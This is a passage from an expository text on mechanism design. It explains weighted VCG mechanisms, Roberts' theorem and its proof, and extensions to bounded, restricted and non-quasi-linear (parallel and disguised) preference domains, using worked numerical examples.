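Fixed-price dictatorships with standard prices are also an extreme case of the weighted VCG mechanism. If only agent 1 has a positive weight, her prices depend only on the constants. With a weight of 1 and constants of 7, 5 and 0, her prices are 7 − 7 = 0, 7 − 5 = 2 and 7 − 0 = 7. An agent with a weight of zero faces a price of zero for whatever wins without her and an infinite price for everything else.

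When the dictator is indifferent between several favourites, the other agents can influence the choice and may have to pay. Suppose agent 1 values c at 11 instead of 10, so that b and c both give her a utility of 4. Of the two other agents, agent 2 would pay up to 5 to have b instead of c, and agent 3 would pay up to 3 to have c instead of b. A VCG mechanism between b and c then chooses b, and agent 2 pays 3. Agent 2's list is (∞, 3, 0) and agent 3's is (∞, 0, 5), and both are standard. Ma and colleagues still count this as a fixed-price dictatorship, since the dictator always gets one of her favourites at the fixed prices.

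### How a faulty mechanism gives itself away

A mechanism that is not strategy-proof must break one of the two conditions. One can test the price condition by holding everyone else's reports fixed and varying one agent's. If her payment changes while the winner stays the same, the type that pays more can gain by imitating the type that pays less.

The bridge costs 100 and is worth 60 to one citizen and 50 to another. The VCG charges did not cover its cost, so suppose the town builds it whenever the reported values total at least 100, and splits the cost in proportion to the reports. If both citizens are honest, the first pays 100 × 60/110, or about 54.5. If she reports 50 instead, the town still builds the bridge and she pays 50. The bridge has two prices for her even though the other citizen's report hasn't changed, so she has no price list.

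Breaches of the agreement condition can be harder to spot, because each agent's prices may look fine on their own. Suppose the group halves the VCG charges, so that agent 1 faces (0, 2, 4.5) and agent 2 faces (5, 2, 0). Neither can influence her own prices, and both lists are standard. But agent 1's utilities are now 0, 4 and 5.5, so she wants c, while agent 2's are 4, 3 and 0, so she wants a. The mechanism still chooses b. Agent 1 can gain by reporting that c is worth 12 to her, which gets her c and raises her utility from 4 to 5.5. No other choice rule would help at these prices, because no alternative is a favourite of both agents.

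The same problem arises in auctions, where the bidders' choices can differ but must be possible together. *GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) gives an example with two items in which one bidder's best choice is the first item and the other's is both, so they both want the first. The auctioneer could let them choose and then scale back what each gets. But then what the first bidder gets depends on the second bidder's choice, which depends on the second bidder's prices, which depend on the first bidder's own bid. Scaling back therefore makes the allocation feasible but violates the price condition.

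Wang and colleagues instead raise the prices of the conflicting choices, based only on the other bidders' bids. This is always possible in an auction, because a bidder prefers to buy nothing if prices are high enough. An agent in a group decision does not have that option, because the winning alternative applies to her too. If prices are high enough to make her choice agree with the others' in every case, she has no influence on the outcome.

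Agents can also disagree under the ordinary VCG mechanism, without the designer's mistake of halving the charges, if their types are not quasi-linear. For example, if the agent with utilities −z, 6 − z and 30 − 3z reports her willingness to pay honestly, agent 2 still wants b but she wants c. Any strategy-proof mechanism on a domain that includes her type must use price lists that prevent such disagreements, whatever the other agents report.

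## If money counts the same in every alternative: Roberts' theorem and the domain it needs

Quasi-linear agents never end up in this kind of disagreement if their prices come from a weighted VCG mechanism. Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 that, when their values are unrestricted, a group has almost no other way to prevent it. His theorem does for groups with money what the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does for groups without it. Suppose there are at least three alternatives, every agent is quasi-linear, and her values can be any real numbers. Then every deterministic, onto and strategy-proof mechanism is an affine maximizer. In other words, there is a weight k_i for each agent and a constant C_a for each alternative such that the winner always has the highest

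Σ k_i v_{i,a} + C_a.

No weight is negative, and at least one is positive.

The theorem is about the choice of alternative, but the choice rule, individual rationality and no subsidy together determine the prices, so an agent with a positive weight pays exactly her weighted VCG price. With two agents and three alternatives, the designer therefore chooses only three numbers: the ratio of the weights, and how much to favour each of b and c over a.

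### How a dictator fits in

In the running example, if agent 1 has a weight of 1, agent 2 has a weight of w and there are no constants, the weighted totals of a, b and c are 9w, 6 + 5w and 10. Agent 1's favourite, c, wins if w is below 0.8. The compromise, b, wins if w is between 0.8 and 1.5, and agent 2's favourite, a, wins if w is above 1.5.

Agent 2 has some influence as long as her weight is positive, because her values have no upper limit. Even with w = 0.01, alternative a wins if she values it at more than 1,000. If her weight is zero, she has no influence and the mechanism is a fixed-price dictatorship.

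The constants then set the dictator's prices. With a weight of 1, she pays the largest constant minus the constant of the chosen alternative, so constants of 7, 5 and 0 give the familiar prices of 0, 2 and 7. If all the constants are equal, every alternative is free and she is a full dictator, which Nath, in *Game Theory and Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, lists as a special case of the affine maximizer. Dictatorial mechanisms are therefore among those Roberts' theorem allows, but they are not the only ones.

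Weights of zero also cause a small problem. Roberts asserted the converse of his theorem, that suitable payments make every affine maximizer strategy-proof. Carbajal, McLennan and Tourky (2012), in *Truthful Implementation and Preference Aggregation in Restricted Domains*, show that this is not quite right. Suppose a rule always picks one of agent 1's favourites and, when she has several, picks the one that agent 2 likes least. This rule maximizes agent 1's value, so it is an affine maximizer with zero weight on agent 2. But if agent 1's favourites are b and c, agent 2 can move the choice from c to b by claiming to like b less than c, and no payments can make truthful reporting optimal for her.

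The theorem requires that when the agents with positive weight leave several alternatives tied, the choice among them is strategy-proof for the agents with zero weight. The earlier example, in which agents 2 and 3 settled the dictator's tie with a VCG mechanism, meets this condition. Carbajal and colleagues call rules of this kind lexicographic affine maximizers, and they credit Rozenshtrum with first noticing the problem of ties, in a 1999 master's thesis. The problem cannot arise if each agent can bring about any alternative whatever the others report, because then every weight is positive.

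### Why the rule must be a weighted sum

Dobzinski and Nisan call Roberts' own proof somewhat "magical" in *A modular approach to Roberts' theorem*. Lavi, Mu'Alem and Nisan shortened it in *Two simplified proofs for Roberts' theorem*, and Carbajal and colleagues modelled a more general proof on one of those two. The argument for a finite list of alternatives is as follows.

Fix the reports of everyone except one agent, so that her prices are fixed too. Suppose a wins when her values are v, and b wins when they are v′. She must want the winner at her prices in both cases:

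v_a − p_a ≥ v_b − p_b and v′_b − p_b ≥ v′_a − p_a.

Together these give

v_b − v_a ≤ p_b − p_a ≤ v′_b − v′_a.

So a new report can move the choice from a to b only if it does not lower her value for b relative to a. This property, called weak monotonicity, holds on every domain of quasi-linear types, however small.

Suppose a wins, and then all the agents change their reports so that each agent's value for a rises by more than her value for any other alternative. Then a still wins. Roberts called this property positive association of differences. We can prove it by switching the agents to their new reports one at a time. Weak monotonicity rules out a switch that moves the choice from a to some b, because that agent's value for b has fallen relative to her value for a. Like weak monotonicity, the property does not depend on which values are possible.

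The next step does. An agent's lead for a over b is v_a − v_b. Suppose a wins at one set of reports, and every agent's lead for a over b is larger at a second set. The claim is that b cannot win at the second set, however the values of the remaining alternatives change.

Suppose b did win there. Then we can construct a third set of reports in which each agent's lead for a over b lies between her leads in the first two, and every agent values all other alternatives extremely little. Compared with the first reports, every agent's lead for a over every other alternative has grown, so a still wins. Compared with the second, every agent's lead for b over every other alternative has grown, so b still wins. They cannot both win, so the claim holds. The argument needs the third set of reports to be possible, and this is the first place where the proof uses unrestricted values.

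This lets us compare alternatives in pairs. Let P(a,b) be the set of lists of leads, one for each agent, such that a wins at some reports where every agent's lead for a over b is smaller than that agent's entry in the list. By the claim, b never wins when the agents' leads for a over b form a list in P(a,b). For the VCG mechanism with two agents, P(a,b) contains every pair of leads with a positive sum, such as (−3, 4).

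The proof needs the onto condition here because P(a,b) would be empty if a never won. Since a does win at some reports, lowering the values of the alternatives other than a and b far enough rules those out as winners. So for any list of leads for a over b, there are reports with exactly these leads at which a or b wins. This step again uses unrestricted values. If the mechanism never chooses some alternatives, the theorem still applies to the rest, provided there are at least three.

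With a third alternative c, the sum of a list in P(a,b) and a list in P(b,c) is in P(a,c). To show this, choose reports at which the leads for a over b are just below the first list, the leads for b over c are just below the second, and every other alternative has a very low value. The leads for a over b then rule out b, and the leads for b over c rule out c, so a wins.

Majority voting fails this test. With three agents, a would beat b at leads of (1, 1, −5), and b would beat c at (−5, 1, 1). So a would have to beat c at the sum, (−4, 2, −4), but two of the three agents prefer c there. Tideman and Tullock's example contains the same kind of majority cycle. With only two alternatives, the test does not apply, and majority voting is strategy-proof. But it does not choose by a weighted sum, because two agents with tiny leads can outvote a third with an enormous lead. This is why the theorem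 needs at least three alternatives.

The constants come from the case in which all agents have the same lead for a over b. A common lead above some threshold is enough for a to win, and one below it is not. Adding the leads for a over b and b over c shows that the threshold for a over c is at most the sum of the thresholds for those two pairs. Adding the leads in the opposite direction, from c to b to a, shows that it is at least the sum. So each alternative can be given a constant such that the threshold for a over b is C_b − C_a. For a dictator with constants of 7, 5 and 0 for a, b and c, the threshold for b over a is 2, which is the price of b when a is free.

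Subtracting the thresholds from the leads makes all pairs of alternatives comparable, and adding up the adjusted leads then shows that the adjusted sets are all the same set, P. The sum of any two lists in P is also in P, and so is half of any list in P. If the half were not in P, then its negative (or a list very close to it) would be, and adding that list to itself would let b beat a at leads where a already beats b. The list halfway between any two lists in P is the sum of their halves, so it is also in P, and P is convex.

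The list of zeros lies on the edge of P, so by the separating hyperplane theorem, some hyperplane through zero has all of P on one side. This means there are weights k_i for which the weighted sum of the leads is positive for every list in P. With two agents, the hyperplane is a line whose slope gives the ratio of their weights. No weight is negative, because P contains every list in which all leads are positive. An argument like the one for halves shows that P also contains every list with a positive weighted sum. Putting the thresholds back gives the formula for an affine maximizer.

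### When values have limits

A designer can often be sure that agents' values lie within some range. A lower limit alone does not affect the theorem, because the proof uses only the differences between an agent's values. If her values must be positive, for example, those differences can still be of any size. The same is true of an upper limit alone. With both limits, the differences are bounded, and the smaller domain allows additional strategy-proof mechanisms.

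Mishra and Sen (2018), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, give an example with two agents and three alternatives, where all values lie strictly between 0 and 1. Its rule amounts to this: if agent 1 values c at least 0.5 more than b, c wins. Otherwise the group adds up the two agents' values, takes 1.5 off the total for a, and chooses the highest result. Here are its choices for three sets of values:

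| | Agent 1's values (a, b, c) | Agent 2's values (a, b, c) | Totals after the deduction | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.15 | −0.5, 0.7, 0.65 | b |
| Case 2 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.95, 0.05 | −0.5, 1.05, 0.75 | c |
| Case 3 | 0.5, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.05, 0.9 | −0.5, 0.95, 1 | c |

In case 2, b has the higher total, but agent 1 values c 0.6 more than b and so gets c. The rule is onto, since a wins if both agents value it at 0.9 and the others at 0.1.

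No affine maximizer makes these three choices. Choosing b in case 1 requires 0.45k₂ + C_b ≥ 0.4k₁ + C_c, and choosing c in case 2 requires 0.6k₁ + C_c ≥ 0.9k₂ + C_b. Adding these gives 0.2k₁ ≥ 0.45k₂, so agent 1's weight must be at least 2.25 times agent 2's. Choosing c in case 3 requires 0.85k₂ + C_c ≥ 0.8k₁ + C_b. Adding this to the condition from case 1 gives 1.3k₂ ≥ 1.2k₁, so agent 1's weight can be at most about 1.08 times agent 2's. Both bounds hold only if both weights are zero, but an affine maximizer needs at least one positive weight.

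The rule is nevertheless strategy-proof with the right payments. If agent 1 values c at least 0.5 more than b, agent 2's report does not affect the outcome, and agent 2 pays nothing. Otherwise, agent 2 faces ordinary VCG prices with a constant of −1.5 for a. Her report does not affect which case applies, so she has no reason to lie.

Agent 1 also faces ordinary VCG prices, except that c never costs her more than 0.5 above the price of b. In case 2, an ordinary VCG mechanism would charge her 0.9 more for c than for b. Here her prices for a, b and c are 1.55, 0 and 0.5, which give her utilities of −1.05, 0.1 and 0.2, so she wants c. Whenever the cap lowers the price of c relative to b, a costs her more than 1, and she doesn't want it because all values are below 1.

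If her values had no upper limit, this would fail. Suppose agent 1 in case 2 valued a at 10 and everything else as before. She would want a at a price of 1.55, but c would be the only alternative available to agent 2, so the two price lists would lead to different choices. With the limits, a can win only if b and c both have totals below 0.5, and then neither agent's values for b and c can differ by as much as 0.5. So when the special rule for c applies, a cannot win anyway. The group is then in effect choosing between two alternatives, and the theorem does not hold for two alternatives.

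Mishra and Sen credit the example to an unpublished 2003 paper by Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn and Benny Moldovanu. They add that the example needs at least two agents, because a single agent always faces a fixed price list, and the constants can reproduce any such list.

Roberts' theorem therefore does not prove that a group with bounded values must use an affine maximizer. This remains true for wider ranges. If values lie between 0 and 1,000,000, the same rule works with a deduction of 1,500,000 and a special case at 500,000. The example does not show that other rules are better, and this one gives agent 1 a strange privilege. But a designer who considers only affine maximizers could miss a better rule.

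### When the alternatives get equal treatment

The rule in the example treats the alternatives unequally. It makes alternative a harder to choose, and it lets agent 1 insist on c against b but not on b against c. Mishra and Sen show that such a rule needs unequal treatment of this kind. They call a mechanism neutral if swapping the names of the alternatives swaps them in the result. Suppose each agent's values can be anything strictly between two limits, which may differ between agents but are the same for every alternative. Then every neutral and strategy-proof mechanism chooses the alternative with the highest weighted sum of values, with no constants added.

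Their proof does not need to push the other alternatives down to very low values. Each alternative has a list of values, one from each agent, and under a neutral mechanism only these lists matter. So the mechanism ranks the lists themselves. With three alternatives, any three lists within the limits can occur together, and so the ranking cannot contain a cycle. The ranking also has three further properties:

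- A list that is higher for every agent ranks higher.
- Adding the same amounts to two lists does not change which one ranks higher.
- Small changes in the values never make the ranking jump.

Only a weighted sum ranks lists in this way. If the mechanism also treats the agents alike, the weights must be equal, which gives the ordinary VCG rule.

Mishra and Sen then use this result to prove Roberts' theorem for unrestricted values. They find a constant for each alternative, and adding these constants to everybody's values for the alternatives makes the mechanism neutral. The shifted values must still lie in the domain, and Mishra and Sen suspect that this step needs an unrestricted domain. Their conclusion for limited values fails without neutrality, as the example with values between 0 and 1 shows.

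Neutrality is reasonable when a city planner choosing between an opera house, a school and a park has no preference among them. It is less suitable when the alternatives cost different amounts. A town that wants to build a bridge only if the citizens value it at 100 or more in total has to give the bridge a constant of −100. Carbajal and colleagues point out that the constants can also represent concerns that the agents' values leave out, such as the welfare of future generations.

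### Which restrictions leave the theorem intact

Carbajal and colleagues keep the constants and instead ask how many types the proof needs. They find two conditions. The first, elevation of pairs, provides the third set of reports in the argument about leads. It requires that, for any two of an agent's possible types where her lead for a over b is larger in the second, there is a possible type whose lead for a over every other alternative is larger than in the first type, and whose lead for b over every other alternative is larger than in the second.

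The second condition is flexibility. When the number of alternatives is finite, the condition holds if an agent's values for any two or three alternatives can differ by any amounts while its values for all the others are as low as the proof requires. If the domain meets both conditions and at least three alternatives can win, a choice rule can be made strategy-proof with suitable payments exactly when it is a lexicographic affine maximizer.

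Some domains smaller than Roberts' meet both conditions. Carbajal and colleagues consider a city with several possible projects, each available in several sizes. A daily commuter cares how many lanes a bridge has but not how many people fit into the football stadium. Suppose there are at least five alternatives and each agent is indifferent between at least two of them, though nobody else knows which. An agent can still have any leads among three alternatives, because she can value all the others equally and very low. So Roberts' conclusion still holds.

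They also extend the theorem to infinitely many alternatives, such as all possible ways to divide pollution rights among firms. Without any restriction, the theorem would be empty in this case, because the weighted totals may have no maximum. If each agent's values must change continuously across alternatives, a maximum exists and the theorem still holds in a wide range of settings, even if the values must also change smoothly.

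Flexibility requires leads of any size, so it always fails when values have both an upper and a lower limit. It can also fail without such limits. In the council example, suppose everyone's values for the small, medium and large budgets are single-peaked but otherwise unrestricted. The median rule is onto and strategy-proof without payments, but it is not a weighted-sum rule, since it ignores how strongly people feel. The proof of Roberts' theorem fails here because no agent can value the small and large budgets highly while valuing the medium one very little.

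A shared ranking can lead to stranger results. In another example by Carbajal and colleagues, there are four alternatives, w, x, y and z, and it is common knowledge that neither of the two agents prefers w to any other alternative. Suppose agent 1 values x at 0.7 and the others at 0.2, while agent 2 values y and z at 0.7 and the others at 0.2. If agent 1 pays 0.5 for x, agent 2 pays 0.5 for y or z, and neither pays otherwise, both agents are indifferent between all four alternatives. The mechanism can then choose w without giving anyone a reason to lie. The rule in the example chooses w for a narrow set of reports and otherwise chooses whichever of x, y and z has the highest total. No constant for w can explain this, because w loses at other reports where the competing alternatives are ahead by much less.

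The theorem can also fail when there are only a few possible types. Lin and Tran (2019), in *Two-Player Incentive Compatible Outcome Functions Are Affine Maximizers*, construct a case with two agents who have three possible types each. The table shows the winner for every combination, with the agents' values for a, b and c in brackets:

| | Agent 2: (0, 5, −5) | Agent 2: (0, −2, 9) | Agent 2: (0, 1, 3) |
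|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: (0, 2, 3) | b | a | a |
| Agent 1: (0, 4, 2) | b | a | b |
| Agent 1: (0, 3, 7) | c | c | c |

Suitable payments make this rule strategy-proof. For example, if agent 2 has the values (0, 1, 3), prices of 0, 3 and 4 lead agent 1's three types to choose a, b and c respectively. But no affine maximizer produces the table, because comparing the entries as before shows that agent 1's weight would have to be both at least 14/3 times and at most 3.5 times agent 2's.

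If agent 2's first two types are changed to (0, 5, 4.3) and (0, −2, 0.5), the choices in the table are exactly those of an affine maximizer with equal weights and constants of 0, −4 and −7. Lin and Tran prove that for two agents with finitely many types, changing only one agent's types can always turn a strategy-proof rule into an affine maximizer.

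## If it does not: testing whether types are parallel, and building a mechanism when they are

Roberts' theorem covers only quasi-linear agents, and few people are quasi-linear when the sums are large. But the weighted VCG mechanism requires only that agents choose from a price list as quasi-linear agents would. Ma and colleagues showed how to test for this by checking whether the agents' types are parallel.

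The test uses premiums. An agent's premium for a over b is the extra amount she could pay for a and still be exactly as well off as with b.

### The test step by step

1. Find the alternative that the agent likes least when everything is free. Call her utility from getting it for free her floor.
2. For each alternative a, find the payment that brings her utility down to the floor. This is her willingness to pay, p_a.
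3. Take two alternatives, a and b, where she likes a at least as much as b when both are free. Choose a utility level between the floor and her utility from b for free. Find the payment for a and the payment for b that each give her exactly this utility. The difference is her premium for a over b at that level.
4. Do this for every level in the range and for every pair. The type is parallel if no premium changes from one level to another.

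At the floor, the premium for a over b is p_a − p_b. For a parallel type it must therefore be p_a − p_b at every other level too:

u_a(z + p_a − p_b) = u_b(z) for every payment z from 0 to p_b.

On a graph with payments along the horizontal axis, the two utility curves are then the same curve shifted sideways, though the vertical gap between them may grow or shrink. Ma and colleagues also state the condition in terms of choices. Within the range, the agent's preference between the two alternatives depends only on the difference between their prices.

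Here are three types based on the values 9, 5 and 0, which agent 2 has in the running example:

| Type | Utility from a, b and c | Willingness to pay | Premium for a over b when b is free | Premium for a over b at the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | −exp(−(9 − z)), −exp(−(5 − z)), −exp(z) | 9, 5, 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Square | 9 − z², 5 − z², −z² (for z of zero or more) | 3, 2.24, 0 | 2 | 0.76 |
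| Two-slope | 9 − z/2, 5 − z, −z | 18, 5, 0 | 8 | 13 |

The exponential type passes the test. Its floor is −1, the utility from c for free. The agent's utility is −exp(−s) when she pays 9 − s for a or 5 − s for b, so the premium for a over b is 4 whatever s is, even though her utility falls faster and faster as she pays more.

The square type fails the test. A utility of w corresponds to a payment of √(9 − w) for a and √(5 − w) for b. The payments are 2 and 0 when w is 5, and 3 and about 2.24 when w is 0, so the gap between them shrinks from 2 to about 0.76. This agent is indifferent between a for 2 and b for free, but if both prices rise by 1, she prefers b, which gives her 4 while a gives her 0. *Optimal Strategy-proof Mechanisms on Single-crossing Domains* (2024) uses the same form, θq − t² for a quantity q at a price t, as an example of a positive income effect, which means that people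 pay more for an improvement when they are better off. The premium that Tideman and Tullock's voter would pay for a over b also shrank once she had paid for b.

With the two-slope type, the premium moves the other way. The agent gets utility w by paying 18 − 2w for a or 5 − w for b, so the premium is 13 − w and rises as she becomes worse off. Each unit she pays for a lowers her utility half as much as a unit she pays for b. This could happen if a were a project she paid for later. In their earlier paper, Ma and colleagues point out that the choice of project can affect when people have to pay, and that they may mind early payments more.

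### Why only part of each curve matters

The test ignores what happens below the floor, because a standard price list always includes a free alternative, which leaves the agent at her floor or above. An alternative that costs more than she is willing to pay would leave her below the floor, and however far below that is, it is never her favourite. Negative payments do not matter either, because a standard price list never contains any.

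This is useful when an agent has a limited budget. Suppose she values a at 9, b at 5 and a third alternative at 0, and her utility is quasi-linear until she has spent her savings, after which it drops sharply. If her savings are 10, they cover any payment she could be asked to make for a favourite, so her type is parallel. If they are 6, she will pay only about 6 for a. Her premium for a over b is then 4 when b is free but only about 1 at the floor, so her type is not parallel.

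The range also explains why every type passes when there are only two alternatives. Getting the worst alternative for free already puts the agent at her floor, so comparing another alternative with it involves only one utility level, and the premium cannot vary. With two alternatives, this is the only comparison. With three, as in the table, only the premium for a over b needs checking.

### Shortcuts that can mislead

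The premium at zero payment is not enough to tell whether a type is parallel. This premium is the most the agent would pay to have a instead of getting b for free, and it is 4, 2 and 8 for the three types.

A better shortcut is to check whether a type's premiums add up, because a type whose premiums don't is not parallel. The exponential agent would pay 5 for b over a free c and 4 for a over a free b, and her premium for a over a free c is 9, the sum of the two. The square agent's first two premiums are 2.24 and 2, which sum to 4.24, but the premium for a over a free c is only 3. The two-slope agent's first two premiums are 5 and 8, which sum to 13, but the premium for a over a free c is 18.

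But a type that adds up may still fail to be parallel, because adding up compares only the two ends of the range. Suppose an agent who pays z gets utility 9 − z from a and −z from c. Her utility from b starts at 5 and falls by 2 for the first unit she pays and by 0.75 for each unit after that. She is willing to pay 9 for a, 5 for b and 0 for c. Her premium for a over b is 4 both when b is free and at the floor. At a utility of 3, however, she could pay 6 for a but only 1 for b, so the premium is 5.

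If the group treats her as a quasi-linear agent with values 9, 5 and 0, and the other agent's values are 0, 4.5 and 5.5, then b wins and she pays 1, which leaves her with 3. She could do better by exaggerating how much she likes a, since she would then get a for 5.5 and be left with 3.5.

If the utility functions are smooth, premiums are constant exactly when an agent's curves have the same slope wherever they give her equal utility. As Ma and colleagues put it, her trade-off with money then depends on how happy she is and not on how much she is paying. The exponential agent's curves pass this test, because at any utility level the slope of each curve is the utility itself. The two-slope agent's curves fail, because their slopes are −1/2 and −1 at every level.

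### How willingness to pay replaces value

A parallel type's utility functions can be complicated, but we can predict the agent's choice without them. Faced with a standard price list, she prefers the alternative for which her willingness to pay exceeds the price by the most.

We have seen that she won't choose an alternative that costs more than she is willing to pay. Take two of the others, a and b, with prices t_a and t_b, and suppose she likes a at least as much as b when both are free. Because her type is parallel, b at price t_b is as good for her as a at price t_b + p_a − p_b. So she prefers a if t_a < t_b + p_a − p_b, that is, if p_a − t_a > p_b − t_b.

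A quasi-linear agent chooses in the same way, with values in place of willingness to pay. The proof that the VCG mechanism is strategy-proof relies only on agents choosing this way.

### The generalized weighted VCG mechanism

This is the weighted VCG mechanism with willingness to pay in place of values. It works out every agent's willingness to pay from her report and chooses the alternative with the highest

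Σ k_i p_{i,a} + C_a.

If a wins, an agent with a positive weight pays

[max over b of (Σ_{j≠i} k_j p_{j,b} + C_b) − (Σ_{j≠i} k_j p_{j,a} + C_a)] / k_i.

Agents with a weight of zero pay nothing. The mechanism must break ties without depending on the reports, for instance by a fixed order of the alternatives. Otherwise an agent with zero weight could have a reason to lie, the problem Carbajal and colleagues identified in Roberts' converse.

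Ma and colleagues prove that this mechanism is strategy-proof whenever all types are parallel. As before, an agent's prices depend only on the others' reports. The alternative that would win without her has a price of zero, and no price is negative, so her price list is standard, and the mechanism satisfies individual rationality and no subsidy. Because the list is standard, she most wants the alternative with the highest p_{i,a} − t_{i,a}. The rest of the proof is the same as for quasi-linear agents. These differences rank the alternatives in the same order as the weighted totals, so the winner is her favourite. An agent with zero weight can get only the winner, whatever she reports.

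Suppose agent 1's utilities are −z/2, 3 − z/2 and 5 − z/2, and agent 2 has the exponential type from the table. Neither type is quasi-linear. The group gives agent 2 twice the weight of agent 1 and subtracts 5 from the total for a because a is costly to carry out.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's willingness to pay | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Agent 2's willingness to pay | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Weighted total with constant | 13 | 16 | 10 |
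| Agent 1's prices | 0 | 3 | 13 |
| Agent 1's utility at these prices | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Agent 2's prices | 7.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 2's utility at these prices | −0.22 | −0.05 | −1 |

Alternative b wins, and both agents like it best at their own prices. Agent 1 pays 3 and agent 2 pays 2.

Adding up the agents' utilities instead would make no sense here. Agent 2's utilities all lie between −1 and 0 when everything is free, so agent 1 would nearly always get her way. Willingness to pay avoids this problem because it is measured in money for both agents.

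The agents do not have to describe their utility functions either. Each agent can submit one bid per alternative, equal to her willingness to pay for it, as Ma and colleagues note in the earlier paper, which contains a version of the mechanism with equal weights and no constants. The group has to know that everyone's type is parallel, but not the shapes of their curves.

### Roberts' theorem for parallel types

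Ma and colleagues prove that when types are parallel, willingness to pay is unrestricted and there are at least three alternatives, every deterministic, onto and strategy-proof mechanism that satisfies individual rationality and no subsidy chooses the alternative a with the highest Σ k_i p_{i,a} + C_a. The weights k_i are nonnegative and at least one is positive. The prices then follow as they did for quasi-linear agents, so, apart from ties, every such mechanism is a generalized weighted VCG mechanism.

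A small domain is enough if each agent has one possible type for every list of willingness to pay. For example, agent 1's types could all be quasi-linear and agent 2's all exponential. If several types in the domain have the same willingness to pay, the mechanism has to treat them alike except when there is a tie.

The proof follows the first of the two by Lavi and colleagues, with willingness to pay in place of values and only two other changes. One is the reason that weak monotonicity holds, meaning that a new report can move the choice from a to b only if the agent's liking for b relative to a has not fallen. For quasi-linear agents, this follows from comparing values with prices, whatever the prices are, but for parallel types, comparing willingness to pay with prices is reliable only if the price list is standard. The proof therefore uses individual rationality and no subsidy from the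 start, though Roberts needed neither. Ma and colleagues show that the theorem does not need these two conditions if an agent's utility curves are sideways shifts of each other everywhere, including below the floor and at negative payments.

The other change is to the step where every agent values all but two alternatives extremely little. Willingness to pay is never negative, and it is always zero for the worst alternative, so it cannot be lowered without limit. Ma and colleagues write down the list they want, including negative numbers, then add the same amount to every entry so that the lowest is zero. A list of 4, 3 and −50 becomes 54, 53 and 0. This does not change the agent's leads for one alternative over another, and the rest of the proof uses only these leads.

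### Quasi-linear preferences in disguise

Nehama (2019), in *Almost Quasi-linear Utilities in Disguise*, argues that the theorem does not extend the VCG mechanism to people with real wealth effects, although it seems to. A utility function only represents an agent's preferences. If one function is an increasing transformation of another, both represent the same preferences, and no choice between riskless outcomes can show which is the agent's true utility function.

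The exponential agent is an example because −exp(−x) increases with x, so she ranks every combination of alternative and payment exactly as a quasi-linear agent with values 9, 5 and 0 does. Agent 1 in the last example is another, because doubling all her utilities gives the quasi-linear utilities −z, 6 − z and 10 − z. The mechanism for parallel types gives these two agents the same outcomes as the ordinary weighted VCG mechanism would.

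Something similar holds for every parallel type. Let a be the agent's favourite when everything is free. Because her type is parallel, within the range her utility from b at payment z equals her utility from a at payment z + p_a − p_b. Her utility is therefore the same increasing function of p_b − z for every alternative b, so she ranks outcomes in the range like a quasi-linear agent whose values are p_a, p_b and so on. Ma and colleagues make nearly the same observation in a footnote, where they describe parallel types by people's choices instead of by utility levels.

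So parallel types differ substantively from quasi-linear ones only outside the mechanism's range, which the agent never reaches. Nehama concludes that the positive results for the quasi-linear case are even more fragile than they looked. In their earlier paper, Ma and colleagues also expected people's utilities to fall outside the parallel class in most realistic applications.

Nehama defines a quasi-linear function v_a − z as positively representing an agent's preferences if it ranks two outcomes correctly whenever it gives at least one of them a utility of zero or more. It may rank them wrongly if it gives both a negative utility. A natural case is an auction buyer who can always refuse to overpay, because nobody needs to know which of two excessive prices she would prefer.

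If each agent's preferences have such a representation, the group can run a weighted VCG mechanism on the representations. Nehama proves that this mechanism is strategy-proof as long as the payments never push a truthful agent's represented utility below zero. A converse holds when there are at least three alternatives and each agent has exactly one possible type for every quasi-linear function whose lowest value is zero. In that case, every onto and strategy-proof mechanism that never charges an agent more than her represented value for the winner is a weighted VCG mechanism.

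The proof uses Roberts' theorem without repeating its argument. Any mechanism that works for the disguised agents can be turned into one for ordinary quasi-linear agents. The new mechanism subtracts each agent's lowest value from all her values, replaces her with the disguised type that has this representation, runs the original mechanism, and gives her the result. She still has no reason to lie, and every alternative can still win, so Roberts' theorem applies.

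Nehama's converse requires the representation to be correct for negative payments as well, but it does not require the no-subsidy condition. As a result, neither class of types contains the other. Suppose an agent is quasi-linear with values 9, 5 and 0 when she pays, but any money she receives counts double if a wins. Her type is parallel because the test ignores negative payments, but no quasi-linear function positively represents her preferences.

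In Nehama's example of the opposite case, the agent's utilities are −1 − z/3 for a, −2 − z for b and −3 − 3z for c when no money is paid to her. She is willing to pay 6, 1 and 0, and her premium for a over b rises from 3 to 5, so her type is not parallel. Once she is paid enough for her utility to reach zero, her utilities become −3 − z, −2 − z and −1 − z, which are quasi-linear and reverse her ranking, putting c first. A weighted VCG mechanism can work for her, but only if it pays her at least 3 when a wins, 2 when b wins and 1 when c wins. Nehama's follow-up work covers types that are quasi-linear only when both the payment and the utility are above some limits, which includes both classes.

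### What the payments have to do

Nehama also argues that the VCG mechanism needs only two things: each agent's preferences must separate into a part for the alternative and a part for the payment, and the group must be able to fine each agent on a continuous scale. Textbook accounts, including Nisan's, introduce the mechanism by saying that people can transfer money to each other, which wrongly suggests that money matters because it is a common measure of everybody's gains and losses.

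The scales can differ between agents. Suppose agent 1 in the running example would pay 0, 6 and 10 euros for the three alternatives, and agent 2 would work 9, 5 and 0 hours for them. If the group counts an hour as one euro, b wins, agent 1 pays 4 euros, agent 2 works for 4 hours, and neither could have gained by lying. Counting an hour as two euros is the same as doubling agent 2's weight. The exchange rate affects which alternative wins but not whether the agents have a reason to lie. The drawback of using different units is that it is no longer clear what it would mean for the payments to balance.

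Different representations of the same preferences stop being interchangeable once chance is involved. Suppose the exponential agent can either have b for 4.4 or toss a coin to get it for 3 or 5. The coin toss costs 4 on average, so a quasi-linear agent would take it, but the exponential agent prefers to pay 4.4 for certain. This difference has no effect in a deterministic strategy-proof mechanism, because honesty is best for her whatever the others report, so she never has to weigh the odds. Nehama leaves open which random mechanisms are strategy-proof for disguised agents.

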